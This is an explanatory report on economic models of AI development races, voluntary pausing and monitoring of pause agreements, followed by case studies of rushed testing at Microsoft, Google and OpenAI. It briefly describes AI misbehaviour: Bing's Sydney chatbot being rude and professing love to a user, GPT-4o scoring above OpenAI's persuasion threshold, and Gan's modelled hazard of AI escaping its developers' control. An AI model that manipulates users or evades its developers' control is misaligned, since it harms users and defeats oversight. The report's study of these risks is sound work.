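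In the model, the follower is always less careful than the leader. When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the follower chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the leader chooses 0.4. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game also responded to their position and to their opponent's actions. This is weak support for the model because the main findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, and the players' risks fell only on themselves.

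### More teams

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters and every team abandons safety altogether.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. The authors think this lack of information is close to the real situation, because researchers know their staff and funding but not how hard the problem is.

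Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, but the team runs this risk only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

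With more teams, each team benefits as much as before from cutting safety, but doing so is less likely to cause a disaster, because each team is less likely to win and a losing team's carelessness does no harm. When µ = 2 and enmity is 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

### More information

The paper's least expected finding is that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and enmity 1:

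| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing have no reason to cut safety. If one team cut safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by half a percentage point. But the cut would also add one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where the team was going to win anyway, which would lower its chance of success by the same half point.

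A follower that knows it is 0.2 behind can do much better, because cutting safety by slightly more than 0.2 is certain to put it in front. The leader therefore has to cut safety too to stay ahead. At µ = 2, the lead between two teams is smaller than 1 in three-quarters of races, and in all of these races the leader gives up some safety. Races with very large leads do not offset this loss, because a leader cannot be more than completely safe.

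When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and stays careful, while a weak one skimps on safety. Disaster is then likely only if every team is weak, which happens less often when there are more teams. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. But at µ = 1, where skimping matters more, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. Full information can be safer than private information if both enmity and µ are low, although knowing nothing is still the safest.

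AI companies in 2026 know a good deal about the capabilities of each other's released models, since independent testers score each one soon after its release, but they know less about models their rivals haven't released. The finding is a reason not to publicise how close the competitors are. It doesn't justify keeping safety tests secret, because the three cases differ only in what the teams know about capability.

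### Dividing an industry among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a limited stock of resources to split between speed and safety. The Armstrong model has no such budget, although being careful slows a team down there too. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what they call doom. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

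A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals the fraction of its budget it spent on safety. A firm gets nothing if it loses or if disaster follows. All firms have the same budget and spend a third of it on speed, and one firm is considering raising that to 40%.

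With two firms, the change raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 54.5% and lowers its chance of a safe result from 67% to 60%. Its overall chance of winning safely falls from 33.3% to 32.7%, so it keeps its budget unchanged. With five firms, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 23.1% and its overall chance of winning safely rises from 13.3% to 13.8%, so the firm and its rivals all make the change. Speeding up raises a small firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion because less of the industry's total spending is its own.

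Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, firms go from expecting AGI to do them more good than harm to expecting the reverse, but they still race. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but if there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

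The result about splitting the industry depends on total compute staying fixed. That fits a regulator breaking up a large company better than it fits the past decade, when new competitors such as OpenAI and xAI raised their own money. A new competitor that brings its own compute increases both the number of firms and the total compute, and these changes can affect safety differently. The racing result depends on staying out of the race giving a firm no protection. This is plausible for human extinction, but less so for an accident that bankrupts only the company responsible.

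### Releasing now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when to release a technology, the choice that executives face most often. Two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first of two periods or spend that period on beta testing and decide afterwards. An early release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. The firm pays for only part of any harm. Early release loses money on average in the first period, but a firm that enters before its rival gets a larger share of the market later.

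Suppose each technology has a 70% chance of being safe and testing reveals for certain whether it is. Early release costs a firm $10 million on average. In the second period, if both technologies are safe, the firms share a market worth $100 million. They split it equally if they entered together, and 70–30 in favor of the first entrant if they did not. Entering early therefore gains a firm $20 million in this case, whatever its rival does. If only one technology is safe, its owner gets the whole market regardless of when it entered.

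If the two risks are independent, both technologies are safe 49% of the time. A firm then gains $9.8 million on average by entering early, slightly less than early entry costs, so both firms wait. If the firms have built their technologies in the same way, so that either both are safe or neither is, the chance that both are safe is 70%. A firm then gains $14 million on average by entering early, so both release untested products. They still share the market equally, and each loses $10 million.

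These numbers are invented, but they reproduce two of the paper's results. A race to the bottom becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the firms' technologies become more alike. AI companies use similar methods and data, so their models could well share flaws.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If tests reveal little and the technologies share their risks, each firm would like its rival to release first and discover the problems. Choi and colleagues call the result insufficient entry, because the two firms together would earn more if both released early. As the technologies become more likely to be unsafe, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry, and then to one where neither firm would release early even without competition. In some cases, the firms can settle into either both waiting or both rushing, and a firm rushes only because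 it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues attribute these cases to FOMO, the fear of missing out.

The rush to release depends on the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues justify this assumption by citing the data that early users provide, the use of models to build their successors, and customers' switching costs. The changes of leader during 2026 suggest that the advantage is smaller than they assume for ordinary chatbots. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. Anthropic or OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on machines it controls, but Meta cannot recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. If a firm cannot withdraw its product, releasing it early risks much more harm than Choi and colleagues allow for.

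### When the assumptions fail

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has one winner. Writers in Lawfare object that AI competition has no finish line, that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals, and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first company to enter a market. RAND describes the disagreement as between people who expect imitation to erode an early lead and people who think AGI could make it permanent. The model can represent either view by changing the level of enmity. If the company in second place can still make good profits, enmity is low, and a company with a modest lead can win while being careful. But each company decides how much to cut safety based on how profitable it believes second place would be, and that belief can be wrong.

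The teams also choose their level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call this a static race, in which a firm can never respond to a rival slowing down. They say the same of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Real companies release several AI models a year and watch each other closely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when firms that continually adjust their speed would slow down together. Models with a single choice could therefore be too pessimistic, although they do describe a company that thinks the next release will settle the contest.

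The Armstrong model is too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the example with enmity 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both built their systems and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, instead of 40%. The two might choose different safety levels if they knew that both systems would be built, but any carelessness by the follower would then add to the risk.

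This assumption also affects the finding about the number of teams. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets every player finish a product, and the least careful player sets the risk for all of them. A player who is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. But the paper finds that two rivals can be more dangerous than many. With N players, the benefit of taking slightly more risk is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. A catastrophe would harm a player whether it won or lost, so that harm hardly falls as players are added. In the Armstrong model, the harm falls in proportion to the number of teams.

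Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each company races harder as more companies join, provided the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, individual companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's numerical cases. The safety case for mergers therefore depends on where the danger comes from. Fewer companies probably means fewer independent chances of an accident, but on Polborn's assumptions companies could be most reckless when only two remain.

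The most disputed assumption is that making AI safer always slows development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same reason for this as the delay example, that companies can lose customers to less cautious rivals. A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the Armstrong paper, argued that a team has to make its AI safe in at least some respects for it to work well in the real world. This argument has some support. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same training made OpenAI's larger models more truthful, though not this small one. Companies have a commercial reason to do such work, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that choose their safety spending purely for profit.

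The Armstrong model needs only a small change to include this. Suppose safety lowers a team's score only beyond 0.3, because the work up to that level also improves the product. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity 1, the follower now stops cutting safety at 0.3, since going lower would gain it nothing. The leader can keep its safety at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster drops from 80% to 50%. Competition still leads the teams to cut safety work that slows them down, such as an extra month spent looking for a dangerous ability that no customer would have noticed.

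## When rivals would slow down without being forced to

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and ask what such a slowdown would require.

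The one-shot contest does not allow for a voluntary slowdown, because its teams cannot respond to each other. Three papers from the second half of 2026 start from the fact that a disaster at one company could end the profits of all of them. In two of the papers, firms also watch and respond to each other. All three are preprints that have not yet been through journal review.

### Keeping pace with safety research

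Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, released *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Progress accumulates, and a firm that pauses stays where it is. Meanwhile, a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

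There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, there is a yearly risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The less capable firm adds no risk. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at the rate a when it develops at full speed and shrink at the rate b when its rival does. Since a is larger than b, both firms' profits grow when both develop at full speed.

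Suppose that both start at the threshold and keep pace with it. Their profits grow by g(a − b) a year without any risk. With a discount rate of r a year, this is worth

1/(r − g(a − b))

times a firm's current yearly profit. If both race instead, their profits grow faster, by a − b a year, but they face a risk of losing everything. In the simplest case this risk is a constant h a year, and it lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is therefore worth

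1/(r − (a − b) + h).

Pacing is worth more than racing when h is greater than (1 − g)(a − b), that is, when the risk it avoids exceeds the profit growth it gives up. If r = 0.10, a − b = 0.05 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is a risk of 2.5% a year. Pacing is then worth 13.3 years of current profit. Racing is worth 14.3 years if the risk is 2%, and 12.5 years if it is 3%.

### Why preferring to pace is not enough

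At a risk of 3%, both firms would rather pace together than race together. Either of them could still gain by breaking ranks. Let a be 0.08 and b be 0.03. One firm's value, in years of current profit, then depends on both firms' choices as follows:

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Firm races | 15.4 | 12.5 |

A firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. Slowing down alone doesn't make it safer either, because the rival still crosses the threshold.

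But the table assumes that the rival never reacts. If the rival sees the firm speed up and immediately does the same, speeding up brings the firm 12.5 instead of 15.4, which is less than the 13.3 from continuing to pace. Both firms can therefore keep pacing if each will race forever once the other stops. The threat is credible because a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, unless the risk is very high, permanent pacing can be sustained in this way exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing.

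They find three ranges of risk. With constant risk and the numbers above, these are:

| Yearly risk above the threshold | In the example | What firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 2.5% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2.5% to 4% | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 4% | Pacing only |

In the lowest range, a firm that goes at full speed gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. Racing is worth more than pacing in this range, so no threat can make the firm slow down.

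In the middle range, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. One firm cannot turn a race into pacing by setting a good example. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where a firm with a small lead stays safe by keeping to the threshold until its rival catches up, and then both race. Having lost its lead, the firm gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

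Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead slows down even when it knows its rival will not. By slowing to the threshold, it gives up (1 − g)a of profit growth, or 4 percentage points a year in the example, but avoids the whole risk until the rival catches up. Only the leader can do this, because the risk depends only on the leader's capability.

Firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold when safety research advances faster. If the threshold rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs fall to 1% and 1.6%. But if the risk starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold, both cutoffs stay above zero however fast safety research advances. In that case, firms could still end up racing even if safety research almost kept up with them.

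Firms that have already gone well past the threshold may be unwilling to wait for safety research to catch up. A pause stops their growth at once, while the systems they have already built remain dangerous. At a risk of 3%, two equally capable firms in the example would pause if safety research needed less than about 15 months to catch up, and otherwise would race on indefinitely. At 6%, they would wait up to almost six years. So the same two firms might be willing to keep to a safe pace only if they began early.

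The model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the threshold lies. AI companies have no agreed measure of it, so a company could believe its speed is safe while a rival thinks that company has crossed the threshold. The firms in the model hold back only because they fear losing profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

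### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies usually run a new system internally before releasing it. In another version of the model, a firm's capability stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the system. A firm that speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival may then start racing, but it cannot undo the lead.

The more dangerous racing is, the longer a delay the firms can tolerate. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the example firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to 5.2 years if the risk is 3%, but only 11 months if it is 2.6%, where they barely prefer pacing to racing. They cannot pace at all below 2.5%, and above 4% they can keep pacing however long the delay. Joint racing remains a possible outcome at any delay, even when the risk is high. For companies near the lower cutoff, a few months of secrecy could be enough to prevent pacing. Fudenberg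 and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could shorten or remove the delay.

Secret work also becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan shows this for two countries. Each keeps adding compute while honouring the pause, so a secret programme started later advances faster than one started at the beginning. Gan also models companies, assuming that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A secret project started a year into the pause would then go twice as fast as one started at the beginning, and inspectors would have half as long to catch it.

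Monitoring therefore has to become stricter over time. If the burden of monitoring exceeds what a country gains from the agreement, that country has no reason to stay in it. *Agreements Have a Clock* proposes detection standards that tighten as the pause goes on, or an earlier restart date. Companies that kept buying chips during a pause would face the same problem.

### Stopping for good, and distrust

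*Racing to Ruin*, which appeared two months before the pacing paper, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will stop developing the technology when the risk of going on outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm that assumes its rival will stand still. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this, make the same calculation and stop too. Competition can still add risk, because a monopolist would stop at the same point or earlier.

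This reasoning is weaker when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind, and it remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices and stops as well. If that takes long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a race would end in disaster after one year on average. The average delay in noticing would have to exceed 15 years before racing forever became a possible outcome, so delay alone is unlikely to keep the firms in this example racing forever.

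Distrust does more harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is only a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. In the example, if both firms stop now, the outcome is worth 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, it is worth 1.18 years, and a firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74 years.

The firms plan to stop today. A firm that keeps to the plan gets (10 + 11 × 0.74)/12, or about 1.51. It could also carry on until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped:

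| Average time until confirmation | Value if the rival is rational | Average value of waiting | Value of stopping now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.64 | 1.47 | 1.51 | Stop |
| 1 year | 6.88 | 1.65 | 1.51 | Wait |

The sooner a firm can confirm that its rival has stopped, the more attractive it is to wait for that confirmation before stopping too. But the rival reasons in the same way, so neither firm stops. In this example, every equilibrium ends in disaster if confirmation takes between about 7 and 27 months. If it takes longer, the firms may stop together or race. If it takes less time, a firm gains by stopping first when its rival would otherwise keep racing, because a rational rival would soon follow.

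The numbers are extreme, and the companies consider stopping only because they value safety far more than a race. The effect on waiting does not depend on such extreme numbers. Better monitoring can undermine a plan to stop together if the companies distrust each other and the monitoring is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where existing models could still cause a disaster after development stops. A firm then has less reason to stop when the existing danger is already high. Suppose another year of progress would raise profits by 8% but permanently add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of disaster. With a discount rate of 10% and an existing risk of 10%, the added risk costs the firm 0.02/(0.10 + 0.10), or 10% of its value, so it stops. If the existing risk is 30%, the firm already expects to lose most of its future profits, so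 the added risk costs it only 0.02/(0.10 + 0.30), or 5% of its value, and it continues.

### How much faster three laboratories go

Gan (November 2026) compares the speed of competing laboratories with the speed that would be best for them jointly. His model starts when AI can automate the engineering of learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gives a fixed share of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

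Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months spent with dangerous models. At the end, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its chances. A laboratory a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A disaster at any laboratory leaves all of them with nothing.

When three laboratories race, each puts half of its compute into capability research and they finish in 18 months. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the same progress would take 69 months.

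| | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% is almost a complete stop at first. But compute doubles every six months, so after 69 months the laboratories have almost 2,900 times as much, and even that tiny share supports a great deal of research. The result therefore depends on the laboratories continuing to buy chips at this rate for almost six years while hardly using them to build better models.

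The difference in speed comes from what each laboratory gains and loses by delaying another month. Under a common rule, the delay postpones every laboratory's reward by a month without changing its chance of winning. At Gan's discount rate, each month of delay reduces the reward's value by 0.25%, so the laboratories accept any delay that reduces the total hazard by more than that.

A laboratory that delays alone also loses another 2.5% by falling behind in the contest for the prize, which brings its total loss to 2.75%. But its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. It therefore agrees to wait only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%, which is 33 times the 0.25% needed under a common rule.

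In Gan's calculation, racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, bringing it to 75%. The share of this increase that comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If he removes the contest first, the chance falls to 12%, which eliminates 91% of the increase. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger that its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards eliminates the remaining 39% of the increase. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including the better chance of winning the prize.

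The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over the two orders. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the shared hazard accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

### One laboratory's restraint

In Gan's model, a single careful laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06% of its compute and the others change nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 61%. But in the model the other two respond by cutting their own research from 50% to 35% of their compute, which lowers the chance to 57%. The total reduction is about 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

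This partial response is not guaranteed. If the prize is small compared with what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, a modest slowdown by one makes the others speed up. With Gan's numbers, the first small slowdown has no effect on the rivals' pace. The laboratories in his model also choose one research share for the whole period. They cannot promise to slow down if the others do, and such promises are what make pacing possible in the two-firm model, so his result applies to a company that slows down unconditionally.

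Faster safety research made the two firms more willing to pace, but it leads Gan's laboratories to speed up, which cancels part of the safety gain. With 25% more knowledge from each month of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. Because they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, the chance would fall only to 66%.

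### Publishing every finding

The laboratories would slow down without any rule if each published all its findings about capability immediately. They would then share a single frontier, and each discovery would advance all of them equally. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each laboratory's research would also account for a third of both the common progress and the common danger, so it would weigh the two in the same proportion as the industry as a whole. In Gan's calculation, the laboratories' average research share then falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

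Gan lists several ways reality would fall short of this. A company that publishes late keeps a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to hurry that research. Foreign rivals would also read the findings. Microsoft's trouble with BERT also suggests that a company with better machines and engineers could stay ahead even if everybody knew what it knew. Gan treats the danger as AI that escapes its developers' control. His model leaves out criminals who might use the published findings, so it cannot show that publication would be safer overall.

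### Where the numbers come from

Gan's main inputs are assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the choice of three companies are judgements from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation. Gan chose the 50% research share himself, then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose it. He put the 18 months into the model, which produced the 69 months from it.

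The direction of the result holds under some other assumptions. If Gan assumes that a race would take 36 months, the common rule takes 84, and removing the contest first still closes most of the gap. But if he assumes a race shorter than about 13 months, or a chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 12%, no strength of contest makes laboratories settle on a 50% share. Discounting and the shared hazard would then push them beyond 50% even without a prize for arriving early. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median chances of only 5–10%. Those surveys don't assume a race at full speed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a reader who believes the risk is that low cannot use his division of the gap.

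The worked numbers for the two-firm models are illustrations too, since nobody has measured the yearly risk or the speed of the safety threshold.

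## How the pressure to be first reaches testing and release

In the formal models, each team sets its safety level as a single number, but in a company many people make that choice over several weeks. They decide how long to test a new model, which faults to fix, how much to tell the public and whether to keep to the launch date. Executives may set that date before training has finished, and if training then runs late, less time is left for testing and fixing faults.

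### From the end of training to the public

The company's own staff usually test a model first. They check how it behaves in ordinary use and how it could help someone determined to misuse it. Checking for misuse is slow. A model may fail to help with a biological weapon just because nobody asked in the right way, so testers give it tools and many attempts, and sometimes train it further on the dangerous task (fine-tuning). When testers are rushed, they do less of this, and the model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

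Rare faults take many trials to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. If testers hold 5,000 conversations with it, the chance that they never see the fault is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. With 50,000 conversations, the chance drops to 0.7%. If the chatbot holds ten million conversations on its first day, it would produce the fault about a thousand times. Companies can automate such tests, so a shorter schedule doesn't have to mean fewer trials. But software is much better at repeating known tests than at noticing new behavior that nobody thought to test for.

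Outside testers often start while the company is still running its own tests. They include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. None of them has a product to launch, but they depend on the company for access and often get an unfinished version of the model, called a checkpoint. If they have only a few days, they can run tests they have already built but don't have time to design a new one when a result surprises them.

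After testers find faults, the company has to repair them and test again, because training that removes one fault can add another. It can hire more people to run tests in parallel, but it can't test a repair before making it. With a week left before release, the easiest course is to put a filter in front of the model and skip the second round of tests. The filter may block the requests that testers tried but miss the same requests in different words.

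Executives usually decide on the release after a committee has reviewed the results. If the results reach the committee a day before launch, its members have little time to question them, and delaying the launch means cancelling an announcement colleagues have already prepared. The company should publish its system card with the model. If the card comes later, independent researchers cannot question the tests until the public is already using the product.

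A rushed test does not prove that a rival caused the rush, because managers in every industry impose deadlines and software companies release faulty products even without competitive pressure. The most convincing evidence is an internal document or testimony that gives a rival as the reason. Two launches in the same week may be a coincidence. Even if a company moved its launch to get ahead of a rival's, it might not otherwise have tested for longer.

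### Bing and its trial in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021 and provide for a review of powerful models before their first release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the trial to The New York Times (Roose, 2024). Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in those tests. After the article appeared, it confirmed Kokotajlo's account and added that the board had approved the tests later. According to a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the trial.

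Users in India soon encountered behaviour that a review is supposed to catch. On 23 November 2022, one of them complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude chatbot in Bing that had said, "I am perfect and superior." Microsoft launched the new Bing to a wider public eleven weeks later. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about inaccurate or bizarre answers. Within days of the launch, the chatbot told Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, as Fortune (2023) recounted. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions because long ones confused the model. The limit required no new training, so Microsoft could have imposed it before the launch.

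Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old name for a chat feature based on earlier models. It said it had been testing the feature in India since late 2020 and that those tests had informed its work on the new Bing. The rude answers of November may therefore have come from a model older than GPT-4. Either way, Microsoft had received the complaint before it launched a chatbot with the same fault.

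The evidence that a rival caused the unapproved trial is weak. Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, points out that the complaint came a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rush that ChatGPT set off cannot explain the trial. Microsoft wanted to take customers from Google, but no published document or testimony connects the missing approval with Google. The trial was small, and staff who ran such experiments all the time may not have considered it a release.

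The evidence is better for Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Satya Nadella named Google as the target that day. A New York Times investigation two months later, reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies. The employees said that ChatGPT's success had made both companies more willing to take risks. Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in writing in 2022 that such a chatbot could spread disinformation. That October the company moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and the few who remained joined the daily meetings of the Bing team as it hurried to launch. Microsoft dismissed them in March 2023.

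Also in March, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems they could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term just because it started first, sometimes by only weeks. His message plainly shows how one executive thought about the pressure to be first, but he wrote it a month after Bing's launch, so it doesn't show why Microsoft launched when it did.

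Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that six years of earlier work on AI ethics had let the company move quickly, and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, gave a reason for early release unrelated to Google. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes his remark to Axios that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab." Competition probably affected the timing, but no witness has identified a test that Microsoft dropped because of it.

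### Google's reviewers and Bard

The clearest case is Google, which built a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and judged it too risky to release, according to people who knew the process. After ChatGPT came out, Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported this in January, along with memos in which Meta's staff urged the company to approve AI products faster. The New York Times had also seen a Google presentation about plans to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

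Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told executives on the company's review council at a meeting that Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that assessed the risks of new products, later summed up Walker's message for her staff as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line," according to a recording that the Times reviewed.

In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard. People familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release Bard because it was an experiment. She also said that she had corrected wrong assumptions and listed more risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had kept the release small because of those debates.

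Google turned down one chatbot, Meena, saw a rival succeed with another, then changed its review process and released Bard. Documents and a recording support each of the later steps, so the evidence that competition weakened the review is strong. There is weaker evidence that this left anyone worse off. Bard had three more years of research behind it than Meena, and the safeguards and disclaimers that Gennai described may have addressed some of her reviewers' concerns.

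Bard's first public mistake is a weaker example, although more people remember it. Olson noted in *Microsoft, Google risking a lot in chatbot-search race* that Google had announced the chatbot on 6 February, hours before Microsoft's Bing event. In Google's promotional example, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after the demonstration, according to Fortune (2023). A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week.

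The timing suggests haste, but carelessness explains the mistake equally well, since anyone in the marketing department could have checked the answer in a minute. Investors had also just watched Microsoft challenge the business that earns Google most of its money, so the mistake alone doesn't account for the $100 billion loss.

### One week for GPT-4o

The release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which was new and covered catastrophic risks. In July, The Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Fortune (2024) reported nine days rather than a week, and the two sources may have counted from different starting points.

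A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests were done in a single week. He said he had warned executives in April that time would be short, and they had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that the group would have little time to study them. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

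The fallback was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a model that had failed, but it helped only if a week was long enough for testers to find a failure. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If that report is right, in its hurry OpenAI missed the kind of result that the tests were meant to find before launch.

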